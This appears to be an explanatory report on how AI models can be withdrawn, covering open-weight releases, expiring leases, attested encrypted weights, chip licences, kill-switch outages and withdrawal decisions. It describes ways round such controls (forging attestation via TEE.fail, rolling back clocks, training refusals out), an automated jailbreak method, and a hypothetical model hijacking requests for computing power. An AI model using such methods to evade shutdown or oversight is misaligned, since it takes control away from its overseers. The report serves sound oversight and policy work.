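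In November 2025, Google removed the open-weight model Gemma from AI Studio, a website for trying out its models, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her. Google said it had never meant Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions. Developers could still use the model through an API, and anyone could still download it.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2, a language model, then took them down about a day later because they had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. By then other people had downloaded the files, and some put them back on Hugging Face, as the licence allowed.

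A downloadable model can easily spread beyond its developer's control within a day. Suppose 1,000 people download it before the developer deletes it, and each has an independent 1% chance of reposting it. The chance that nobody reposts it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. One repost is enough to keep the model available, because everyone else can then download it from there.

Removing a model's download page can still disrupt honest users. In August 2024 the company Runway removed its Hugging Face page for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Software that fetched the model from that address failed until someone directed it to another copy. People who already had the file on their disks were unaffected.

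Removing the copies themselves is much harder. Meta had given its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers, but in March 2023 somebody leaked it as a torrent, in which users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that helped people get the model, and some complied. A torrent has no central website to receive a notice, and the copies kept circulating.

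Website operators who want to help can find exact copies of a file by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. But any change to the file produces a different hash, and people often change weights for innocent reasons, such as compressing them to fit on a laptop. To find altered copies, the operators would have to recognise the model from its structure or its answers, which takes more work and leads to more mistakes. Neither method would find copies on private disks.

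A developer might persuade large companies to delete their copies, since these companies have reputations to protect and lawyers to advise them. That could end most public use of the model, but people who want it for an attack would keep their copies.

### A risk or a protection

People who worry about open weights and people who favour them mostly agree that a release is permanent, but they disagree about whether this is a danger or the main advantage.

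In its July 2024 report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration considered whether the government should restrict the release of open weights. It examined how much risk they added beyond hosted models and other existing tools, and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to gather evidence on the risks and be ready to act if they grew. This is a sensible approach to later models, but it cannot help with one that turns out to be dangerous after its release.

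When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it acknowledged that attackers could retrain them to remove their refusals, and that it would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. Before the release, it therefore trained the larger model as an attacker might, making it as good as it could at harmful biology and hacking tasks. The retrained model did not reach OpenAI's threshold for high risk, but future retraining methods might produce one that does.

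The argument for copies that cannot be switched off is that a provider's switch can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, favoured open models partly because start-ups could use them without depending on a closed model's provider. Less than a year later, an order from the same administration cut off every user of Fable 5, including Americans whom the order did not cover. A business running an open-weight model on its own machines would have kept working as usual that weekend.

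A buyer that objects to a supplier's refusals, as the Pentagon did, could also take an open-weight model and train the refusals out without asking anyone's permission. The licence might still forbid some uses, but many forbid very little. The buyer would depend on the developer only for later versions, and if the developer stopped publishing its weights, the buyer could switch to another that still did.

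This protection helps organisations most when they own the hardware to run the models. The largest open-weight models need servers that few households or small firms own, so many people rent access from a hosting company. That company can cut them off as easily as Anthropic can cut off its own users. They are still better off than users of a closed model, because they can move to another host that runs the same weights and get nearly the same answers.

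Either side's potential gain depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones, which by late 2026 was a matter of months. If the lag is short, withdrawing a hosted model keeps its abilities from attackers only briefly, until a downloadable model catches up. Anthropic's test of Kimi K2.7 on the flaws in Amazon's report suggests that for some tasks there may be no delay. A short lag also gives a business that loses its hosted model a better open substitute.

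A lead of a few months over open models can still matter. If a hosted model finds flaws that no open model can, defenders with early access have those months to repair the flaws before attackers can find them using models on their own machines. The argument for keeping the most capable models where the developer can switch them off is strongest during that period, provided that defenders use it. Many would not finish in time, because organisations install patches slowly.

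## Expiring keys and licences for models run elsewhere

A developer can hand over a copy of a model and still withdraw it later if the copy runs only with a permission that expires. The developer renews the permission for as long as it is willing to let the model run. If it stops renewing, each copy stops when its permission runs out. The developer does not need to send the customer's machine an order to stop, which the customer could block because they control the machine's connections.

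### Leases

Computer scientists call a permission of this kind a lease. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed it as a way to keep copies of files up to date. Workstations on a network kept local copies of files from a central server, and these copies went out of date when somebody changed the original. Under the proposal, the server sent each file with a lease of, for example, ten seconds. During that time the workstation could use its copy without checking, and the server would not change the file without the workstation's agreement. If the workstation had crashed or the network was down, the server waited for the lease to run out and then made the change. By then the workstation was no longer using the old version, so the server did not need a reply from it.

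Longer leases mean fewer checks. If a workstation reads files *r* times a second and a lease lasts *t* seconds, one check covers 1 + *rt* reads. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second, so a ten-second lease cut checks to about 10% of the number needed without leases. Lengthening the lease further saved little, because the server's total traffic was already within 5% of what it would have been with leases that never expired.

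AI models can use short leases and still avoid most licence checks. A busy model might answer 100 requests a second, so even a one-hour lease replaces 360,000 checks with one. Customers still have a reason to want long leases, because they need to keep working when the developer's licence server is down.

### How long a copy can run offline

Let a lease last *L* hours, and let the customer's software renew it every *R* hours. If the developer decides to withdraw the model just after a renewal, a copy that is offline can run for the full *L* hours. If the licence server fails just before a renewal is due, the copy got its current lease *R* hours ago and has only *L* − *R* hours left. So:

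*longest time to withdraw = L*

*longest outage the customer is sure to survive = L − R*

With a 24-hour lease renewed every 6 hours, withdrawal can take up to 24 hours. During an outage, the customer's software will keep running for 18 to 24 hours, depending on when it last renewed the lease, so the customer can count on only 18.

| Lease | Renewed | Longest time to withdraw | Outage the customer is sure to survive |
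|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Every 10 minutes | 1 hour | 50 minutes |
| 24 hours | Every 6 hours | 24 hours | 18 hours |
| 7 days | Daily | 7 days | 6 days |
| 90 days | Every 30 days | 90 days | 60 days |

The longest of these might suit an air-gapped network, where staff would have to carry each renewal in on a disk.

Renewing more often narrows the gap between the two figures but never closes it. A developer that promises its customers they can get through a three-day outage also accepts that a withdrawal may take more than three days. Better engineering cannot remove this limit, because a copy that has lost contact cannot distinguish a crashed licence server from one the customer has blocked with a firewall, so it will keep running in both cases.

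Suppose a million copies have 24-hour leases and their renewals are spread evenly around the clock. When the developer stops renewing, the copies shut down between 18 and 24 hours later, after 21 hours on average. This makes 0.875 million copy-days of exposure, about six times that of the hosted model withdrawn in 3.5 hours, but a fiftieth of the exposure left by patching over 90 days.

The developer can also design the software to stop as soon as it receives a refusal, instead of when its lease expires. Connected copies would then stop within 6 hours. Only a customer who deliberately blocked the refusal would get the full 24 hours, but a developer withdrawing a dangerous model has to plan for that customer.

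Gray and Cheriton also noted that a lease depends on the holder's clock. If the clock runs slow, the holder may keep using a lease after it has expired on the server. They treated this as a rare fault. But a customer who wants to keep a withdrawn model has a motive to set the clock back, so a lease on a model needs a clock that the customer cannot change.

### Fail-open and fail-closed

A system that cannot reach the service that grants permission can either stop (fail closed) or carry on (fail open). A lease works as a means of withdrawal only if the copy fails closed when the lease ends.

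For years, most web browsers loaded a website even when they couldn't check whether its certificate had been revoked. A certificate proves a site's identity and is signed by a company called a certificate authority. If a thief steals the site's private key, as attackers could through the Heartbleed bug, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires. Browsers checked for revocation by sending the authority a query when the user opened the site. Most loaded the site if no answer came, because otherwise a fault at one authority would have made thousands of websites unreachable.

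This made the check nearly useless against a capable attacker. To impersonate a bank with a stolen key, an attacker usually has to control part of the victim's network connection, which also lets them block the check. In 2012, Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared such checks to a seat belt that snaps when you crash. Chrome stopped making them by default and relied instead on a list of important revocations that Google sent to browsers.

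The industry has since moved towards certificates that expire quickly. Its rules cut the maximum lifetime of a public certificate from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will cut it to 47 in 2029. Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, shut down its service for answering revocation queries in August 2025, and made certificates lasting about six days available to everyone in January 2026. Browsers show a full-page warning when a certificate has expired, so someone who steals a site's key can use the matching six-day certificate for at most six days. But the site now depends more on the authority, because if it renews every three days, it can only be sure of surviving an outage there of about three days.

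If a model on a customer's machine fails open, meaning it keeps running when it can't check its licence, anyone can defeat the withdrawal by unplugging the machine's network cable. Failing open may still be the right choice where the customer is trustworthy and a sudden stop would be dangerous, as with a model that helps an ambulance service sort emergency calls. The developer would then rely on the customer to cooperate, as it does with an ordinary contract.

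### Encrypted weights

Customers who have unencrypted weights can load them into a program that doesn't check the lease. To prevent this, the developer can encrypt the weights and apply the lease to the decryption key. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose weights that only specific approved devices can decrypt, so that a developer can deploy a model on machines it doesn't own.

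The key server, which the developer runs, has to confirm what kind of machine it is dealing with before it releases the key. It does this by remote attestation, in which a chip sends signed evidence about itself and the software it is running. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The developer sends the customer the encrypted weights. The customer can copy the file freely, but it is useless without the key.
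2. The customer starts the machine. A protected part of the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software as it loads.
3. The key server sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip returns a report containing the fingerprint, the random number and a temporary public key. It signs the report with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
5. The key server checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip, that the random number is the one it just sent, and that the fingerprint matches approved software. It also checks that the customer may still use the model.
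6. If all of this is in order, the server encrypts the weights' key so that only that chip can read it, adds an expiry time, and sends it.
7. The chip decrypts the weights inside protected memory, which the machine's owner cannot read, and the model starts answering requests.
8. Before the key expires, the machine goes through steps 3 to 6 again.

The random number stops a customer from recording one good report and sending it again later from a different machine.

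To withdraw the model, the developer marks the customer as no longer permitted, and the next renewal fails at step 5. But the machine still has the old key and the decrypted weights in memory. If nothing erased them, the model would keep running until somebody restarted the machine, and servers can run for months without a restart. The approved software therefore has to erase both when the key expires. The developer can rely on this because the server released the key only after checking the software's fingerprint.

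If the key is kept only in memory, a machine that loses power while the licence server is unreachable loses its key and cannot get another. A customer who expected the service to keep running for 18 hours then loses it immediately. The software can avoid this by saving the key on disk, locked to that chip and with the same expiry time.

The scheme depends on the hardware being secure. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered secret keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key can forge a report for an unprotected machine, receive the key that decrypts the weights, and keep the weights permanently. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a customer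 with its own server room has. Encrypting the weights is therefore a reasonable control for a business that would rather not break its contract, but it may not stop a determined thief.

Google made its Gemini models available on customers' own premises in August 2025, using Nvidia chips that can keep data encrypted while they work on it. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published design principles for systems that release keys only after attestation. This encryption keeps the customer from copying the weights, but the developer can switch the model off only if the keys also expire.

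### When the customer holds the key

The customer can also control the switch. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model hosted by a cloud company on the bank's own records. Amazon Bedrock and similar services let the bank encrypt its version with a key that the bank manages. If the bank suspects a leak, it can disable the key without the cloud company's agreement, and the company can no longer load the model. A copy already in memory may keep running, as in the developer's case, unless the service checks the key again or shuts the copy down.

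Disabling a key is reversible, but deleting it makes the encrypted model permanently unreadable. Amazon's key service normally waits at least seven days before deleting a key, so that the customer can cancel.

The developer and the customer can each hold a key, with both keys needed to run the model, so either party can stop it. This would suit a bank that worries about leaks, but not an army that worries about its supplier, because it gives the supplier the switch that the Pentagon feared.

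### Licences built into chips

Encrypting the weights doesn't help with a model that anyone can download. Some researchers therefore propose putting the licence in the chip, which would stop working without a licence, whatever model it was running.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed adding a security module to the specialised AI chips used in data centres. The module would stop the chip from working unless its software was up to date and, where the rules required a licence, the chip had a current one from the manufacturer or a regulator. The main purpose was to enforce export controls. If a smuggler took a chip to a country where the United States forbids its sale, the licence would expire and nobody would renew it. CNAS noted that leading chips already had some of the parts, but that commercial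 versions could not withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It estimated that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to make them secure enough.

A licence can expire after a set amount of computation instead of a set time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes such a licence as a temporary password that unlocks that amount, after which the chip shuts down or slows. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that this can work without an internet connection, because people can carry the requests and renewals by hand.

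Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. It scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip, and each block controls some simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as routing data. A block works as follows:

- Its allowance is zero when the chip powers on.
- It produces a random number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever grants licences.
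- The licensor signs that number, and the block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
- Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left.

Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. To unlock a stolen chip, a thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie's main concern is a secret project, with a billion dollars to spend, to unlock at least 10,000 chips.

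Counting operations removes the need for a trustworthy clock, but it also removes the time limit. A chip with enough allowance for one day at full speed could run at 1% of that speed for 100 days. The total work would be no greater, so the limit is fine for preventing someone from training a large model, but it is much less useful if a few answers from a dangerous model could do harm.

Petrie and Aarne's group propose a more flexible design, in which a separate processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, would monitor everything going in and out and could enforce rules about it. It might require a licence only for very large training runs, or block the chip if the owner did not install an update every three months. Petrie and colleagues also suggest basic rules for a chip whose licence has lapsed. It might still run in a small group of chips, or run particular models that the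 authorities had approved as safe. This would limit the licensor's power over the owner, but if an approved model later turned out to be dangerous, nobody could reliably withdraw the approval, which is the problem licences were meant to solve.

None of this can affect the chips already in data centres unless their existing software can support a weaker version. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such proposals, describes hardware off-switches as still largely theoretical, and notes that new chips take years to design and longer to replace old ones. It also describes a gentler scheme from the research organisation RAND, which would slow a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires.

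### Nvidia's objection

According to Fortune (2025), China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, on 31 July 2025 and demanded that it explain claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and switched off remotely. The following month, Nvidia responded to critics in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, saying that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them.

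Nvidia argues that a kill switch is a single point of failure, and that attackers would look for a way to use it. Its chips are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as data centres. The company cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and people trusted it less because officials might gain access. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a customer's car.

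Part of this objection does not apply to the chip-licence proposals. Nvidia objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge, but CNAS rejects secret back doors, and Petrie and colleagues want a fully open design that anyone can audit. CNAS's proposal also mainly covers data-centre chips, so it would not affect most scanners and games consoles. In a later paper, CNAS (2024) cites Apple's Secure Enclave as a well-designed hardware control. It is a module in iPhones and MacBooks that lets only legitimate operating systems run. The comparison is limited, because the Secure Enclave mostly protects the owner from other people, while a licence lets somebody else stop the owner from using the chip.

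Nvidia is right about the single point of failure. Petrie acknowledges that anyone who stole the licensing keys could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed them all could permanently disable the chips. He suggests keeping backups in several places, making licences last for days so that a network failure does not stop the chips, and requiring several parties to sign each licence.

If five organisations hold keys and any three can sign a licence, a thief must steal three keys, and licences can still be issued when two organisations are out of action. If all five must sign, theft is harder still, but any one of them can stop every chip by not signing. When the five are governments, the number of signatures required also determines which countries can shut down the others' data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats this political problem as the main objection,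 ahead of any technical one, and China's reaction to the H20 supports that view.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is the bill that Nvidia's critics most want Congress to pass. It would require some means of checking whether exported AI chips had been diverted to a forbidden country, but it would not create a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, defends the bill in *The Chip Security Act*, which favours timing a signal to the chip and back. Because a signal cannot travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The group says this method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles.

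The group replies to Nvidia that the bill forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes, from an earlier version than the one a House committee approved in March 2026, says only that the act "may not be construed as requiring" one. A chipmaker could still choose to build a kill switch, though officials could not use the act to demand it.

The feasibility of the tracking is also disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements potentially infeasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

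*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) explains that the March version gives the Commerce Department a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement, and lets it choose among several methods, including inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the text calls for "periodic" inspections, not surprise ones, so a smuggler might have time to move chips back before the inspectors came. Even perfect tracking would only tell officials that a chip was in the wrong place. To stop it from running, they would still need a licence they could refuse to renew.

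The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*Chip Security Act*). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to add the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. By 9 December the three were in the House's final version, and The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

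## When the switch fails or is triggered by mistake

A provider can withdraw a hosted model in seconds because every server reads the same setting. If an engineer changes that setting by mistake, the mistake reaches everyone just as quickly. An engineer trying to switch off an old version might type the name of the current one, and millions of people would lose it before anybody noticed. A hosted provider can repair the damage on its own machines. CrowdStrike could not do this after its faulty update because the damage was on its customers' machines.

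Google and Cloudflare have published detailed accounts of errors that spread in this way. Both companies were using the kinds of controls that can withdraw an AI model, although neither was trying to withdraw one.

### Google's red button

Each request to Google Cloud passes through Service Control, software that checks whether the customer is allowed to make the request and is within its quota. Service Control runs separately in each region, but Google copies policy changes to every region within seconds.

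On 29 May 2025 Google added a new check to Service Control. According to Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces, the company released the code one region at a time and saw no problems, because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived and none did during the release. Google had prepared a "red button" to turn the new check off.

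At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the system. The new code couldn't handle them, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region. Engineers were investigating within 2 minutes and had found the cause within 10. The red button was ready after about 25 minutes and had reached every region within 40. Smaller regions then began to recover. In one of the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they needed, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

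Vertex AI, Google's service for running AI models, recovered last, at 6:18 pm, according to Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025). A fault in a quota check therefore gave some customers trouble reaching hosted models for over seven hours. Google's status page had also failed, so the company did not post its first notice until about an hour after the crashes began.

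Google froze changes to Service Control and promised to send out global data in stages to catch errors along the way. It also promised to put changes to critical programs behind settings that are off by default, and to keep its status page running during outages.

Google also promised that Service Control would fail open, letting requests through if a check broke. This is sensible for quotas, but if a provider used the same check to withdraw a dangerous model, a crash could make the model available again.

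### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare scores requests by how likely they are to come from a bot. Its scoring software needs a file listing the traits to look for, and the company sends a new file to its whole network every few minutes because bots change their tactics quickly. Cloudflare (2025) reports that at 11:05 UTC on 18 November it changed the permissions on a database, and a query that helped build this file began to return duplicates. The file normally listed about 60 traits. The new one exceeded the software's limit of 200, and the programs that route traffic crashed.

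Customers' websites began showing errors at 11:28. ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring service, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies affected.

Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so some files were good and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's servers, also happened to go down. They were not confident the file was the cause until 13:37. They stopped the bad files at 14:24 and had a good one in place everywhere by 14:30, though some services did not recover until 17:06. For part of this time, most customers who were not already logged in could not reach the dashboard that controls their settings.

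Cloudflare's plans after this outage included more global kill switches. Seventeen days later, one of its existing kill switches triggered another outage.

On 5 December, engineers were gradually introducing protection against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so they turned the tool off with the kill switch. Cloudflare (2025) says that they followed the written procedure and had used the switch several times before, but never on this type of rule, which runs another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule but then looked for its results, found none, and returned an error instead of the customer's web page.

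The change was complete at 08:48, a minute after it began. Automatic alerts followed at 08:50, and engineers had reversed the change everywhere by 09:12. Affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. The bug had been in the code for years. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that a system meant to improve reliability had caused the damage.

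By May 2026 Cloudflare had built a tool called Snapstone to release settings changes gradually. A program that receives a file it can't read now keeps using the last good one. If it has no good file, it fails open or closed, whichever Cloudflare judged better for that service. The company has also begun running separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. It updates free customers first, so a bad change should affect only a small share of them before the system reverses it.

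An AI provider that copied these changes would need to make an exception for withdrawal, because the last good settings might date from before the withdrawal and still have the dangerous model switched on.

### The Fable 5 billing error

On 17 July 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic restored Fable 5, users could not select it. Pingoru's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026) preserves the company's notices. Anthropic began investigating at 18:32 UTC and four minutes later confirmed that the problem affected its chat service, Claude Code and other products. Its software was wrongly requiring usage credits, which customers buy on top of a subscription. Anthropic applied a fix at 18:48 and told users they might need to restart the application. It closed the incident at 19:43.

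The incident was therefore open for 1 hour and 11 minutes, although some users probably regained access after about 16 minutes. Others may have waited longer because they didn't know they had to restart.

The demand for credits may have been a planned change that took effect too soon. Sood's *Claude just delayed the Fable 5 paywall again* (2026) had reported that subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 19 July and were expected to need credits after that. A similar error on 20 July affected some customers on Anthropic's Max plan, which included Fable 5. According to IsDown's *Fable 5 requiring usage credits on Max plans* (2026), the incident ended about eight hours after Anthropic advised restarting Claude Code.

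Subscribers lost access to Fable 5 in July just as they had in June, although nobody had decided to withdraw it and nothing was wrong with the model. This happened because a billing rule and a safety order can both block access through the same check on what an account may use. A provider can reduce this risk by keeping the two kinds of rule separate. If the billing check breaks, the provider can then let customers in and lose a little money, while keeping any model withdrawn for safety switched off.

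### Types of failure

| Failure | Example with a hosted model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The switch does not act | Engineers cannot reach the control plane | People keep using a model that the provider meant to withdraw |
| It acts too widely | A block meant for one country applies everywhere | Everyone loses the model |
| It acts without authority | An intruder uses an engineer's account | Users lose the model, or get back one that was off for safety |
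| Nobody can reverse it | Someone deletes the last copy of the weights | The model is gone for good |

On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's engineers were unable to remove a new monitoring service when it caused an outage, because the control plane they needed to remove it was too overloaded to respond. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), the service had made thousands of machines send demanding requests to the control plane at once. Engineers identified the cause at 3:16 pm Pacific time, just as customers began to notice problems. They simultaneously tried three ways of reducing the load, and all services were working again by 7:38 pm.

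The machines running the models also went down, because they relied on the control plane to find one another. OpenAI planned to make these machines less dependent on the control plane. That should prevent some outages, but a model could then keep answering while nobody could reach the controls to stop it. OpenAI therefore also promised an emergency way to access the control plane.

On 11 March 2026, attackers wiped devices at Stryker, a medical technology company. According to the security training organisation SANS (2026), they reportedly used Microsoft Intune, a tool for managing a company's devices from one place. Remote wiping has legitimate uses, such as erasing a lost laptop. An AI provider's switch could also be used without authorisation, either by outside attackers or by an employee who already has access.

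The attackers who hit Stryker erased data, which is much harder to undo than a changed setting. A provider can limit the harm from its own switch by letting it block access to a model but not delete the weights.

A withdrawal can also be too easy to reverse. An engineer fixing an unrelated fault might restore the previous day's settings and accidentally bring back a model that the company withdrew that morning. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, a book by engineers at Google, describes a way to avoid a similar problem with software updates. A list of forbidden versions is kept outside the software, so that going back to an older release does not erase the list. But the company needs a way to remove versions that were listed by mistake, and an attacker might use it to bring back a flawed version.

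### Safeguards and their costs

**Two-person approval.** After the attack on Stryker, CISA (2026) urged organisations to require a second administrator's approval for actions such as wiping devices. Google has a similar policy for its own code and settings. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* explains that the policy limits what one employee can do alone, whether that person is malicious, has lost control of an account or was given access by mistake.

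Suppose 20 people can use a switch and each account has an independent 1% chance of being taken over in a given year. If one account is enough, the chance that an intruder gains control of the switch is about 18%. If the switch needs two accounts, the chance falls to about 1.7%. The real improvement may be smaller, because an intruder who has taken over one account may find it easier to take over another.

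Requiring a second person's approval delays action while that person is reached, and they may be asleep. It also does little to guard against hidden bugs. A second Cloudflare engineer would probably have approved the change on 5 December, since it followed the company's procedure.

Each stage of a gradual release has to last long enough for problems to appear. OpenAI rolled out its monitoring service to all its server clusters in about half an hour. Cached network addresses kept the servers working for up to 20 minutes after the control plane failed, so the rollout continued before anyone saw how serious the fault was. Longer waits between stages would have helped, but during a withdrawal they would leave some users with access to the dangerous model for longer.

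**Rehearsals.** Cloudflare held a drill for more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026 to practise using its emergency controls. A drill takes staff away from other work, and one on live systems can cause an outage. Practising on a small test system is safer but can miss faults that appear only on larger systems, as happened when OpenAI tested its monitoring service. An AI provider could rehearse by withdrawing a little-used model from its live service. The rehearsal should include each kind of rule and customer that the switch covers, because Cloudflare's kill switch had worked in earlier uses but had a bug in the one case the company had never tried.

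Engineers need a way to reach the switch that still works when the service is down. Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own products, so an outage could lock its staff out of the tools they need to end it. It had emergency routes, but only a handful of people could use them. It has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services and given more people access. The extra routes have to be maintained, and giving more people access means there are more accounts an intruder could steal.

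A log of who changed what, and when, helps engineers find a mistake and makes it harder for an employee to misuse the switch unnoticed. The provider should keep the log where people who can use the switch cannot edit it. Logging and monitoring can also cause or worsen an outage. On 18 November, Cloudflare's debugging systems used so much computing power collecting details of errors that they slowed the network further. OpenAI's outage began with a tool meant to improve monitoring.

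Automation can replace some of the steps that people get wrong. Google is working to remove engineers' direct access to live systems, so that they make changes through tools that allow only predictable changes. But automated tools can have bugs too. Cloudflare (2026) reports that an outage on 20 February began with a change meant to automate the removal of customers' blocks of internet addresses. The change was part of the safety programme that followed the earlier outages.

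### Speed and caution

Most of these safeguards make a switch harder to trigger by mistake, and some also make it slower in an emergency. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often mistaken shutdowns and emergencies happen and how much harm each does.

Suppose a provider has to withdraw a dangerous model once every two years. Without a second approver, it also mistakenly switches off a safe model for an hour once a year. Requiring a second approver would prevent nine in ten of these mistakes but delay each real withdrawal by 10 minutes. On average, this would save 54 minutes of needless outage a year and leave a dangerous model running for 5 extra minutes a year. The second approver is worth having unless a minute of access to the dangerous model does more than about 11 times as much harm as a minute without a safe one.

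If the provider instead uses a staged release that prevents as many mistakes but takes 30 minutes, the dangerous model runs for 15 extra minutes a year, and the break-even figure falls to 3.6. A provider might accept that delay for a model that gives poor tax advice, but not for one that is helping people break into hospitals.

A provider could let a single person on duty suspend a model at once, but only for an hour unless a second person confirms it. This would keep most of the speed of one-person control and most of the protection of two-person control. A mistake would last at most an hour, even if nobody noticed it. The provider would have to prevent the same person from renewing the suspension, or one stolen account could keep the model off indefinitely. Restoring a model early, or deleting its weights, would need two people from the start.

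Under this arrangement, however, a justified suspension also ends after an hour if nobody confirms it. The provider could keep several people on call so that at least one is likely to answer. If each has an independent 80% chance of answering within the hour, the chance that nobody answers is 0.8% with three people on call.

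## Who can order a withdrawal, and how the decision is made

Somebody has to notice a problem and decide it is serious enough to act on before staff on call can confirm a suspension. In June 2026, about a day passed between Amazon's chief executive raising Fable 5 with White House officials and the order to restrict it, far longer than it takes to change a setting.

### Noticing a problem

A developer may learn of a dangerous behaviour from its own monitoring, from customers, from outside researchers or from the news. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), researchers who find a jailbreak, a way to prompt a model past its safeguards, often have nowhere safe to report it. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5 and said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels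 around the clock.

That team is likely to have many jailbreaks to assess. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) describes a method for finding them that the UK AI Security Institute developed in February 2026, which needs only the model's replies. The attacker starts with a batch of forbidden requests that the model always refuses, then scrambles their text until some get through. The attacker then adjusts the wording of the attack to increase the share that gets through, while gradually removing the scrambling, until the plain requests work. In April the institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If any jailbreak justified a withdrawal, few models would stay on sale, so somebody has to judge how serious each jailbreak is.

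Automatic monitoring that relies on user complaints can react late when people see few of the faulty answers. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, imagine a model that hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power. Between 1 and 2 am, about 15% of its answers are unrelated to the question, and over the next hour the share rises to 30%. The developer has set an automatic limit that cuts off most customers when users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. But people see only about a tenth of the unrelated answers, because the rest go straight into other software. Even if all of those people complained, only 1.5% of answers would be marked unsatisfactory when 15% were faulty, and the limit would not trip until the faulty share reached 30%.

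In the story, staff take until 5 am to conclude that they are dealing with a hack. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader consults the company's playbook and orders a full shutdown without them.

### Restrictions short of a shutdown

O'Brien, Ee and Williams wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and borrowed much of their approach from computer security. They sort the possible responses into five groups.

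| Restriction | Examples | What users keep |
|---|---|---|
| On users | Ban an account, or admit only approved customers | The full model, for everyone still allowed in |
| On frequency | Cap the number of prompts an hour | The full model, but less of it |
| On capabilities | Filter answers, shorten the text the model can take in, stop customers fine-tuning it | A weaker model |
| On uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, or stop the model browsing the web | The model for other work |
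| Shutdown | Take it off the market, cut the power, destroy the weights | Nothing, or an older model |

A developer can combine these measures to suit the threat. A cap on prompts would hamper someone trying to flood a country with false news stories, but would do little to stop someone who needs a single recipe for a pathogen. Admitting only approved customers keeps the model available to an ambulance service while everyone else is temporarily cut off, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that attackers might break into the approved accounts.

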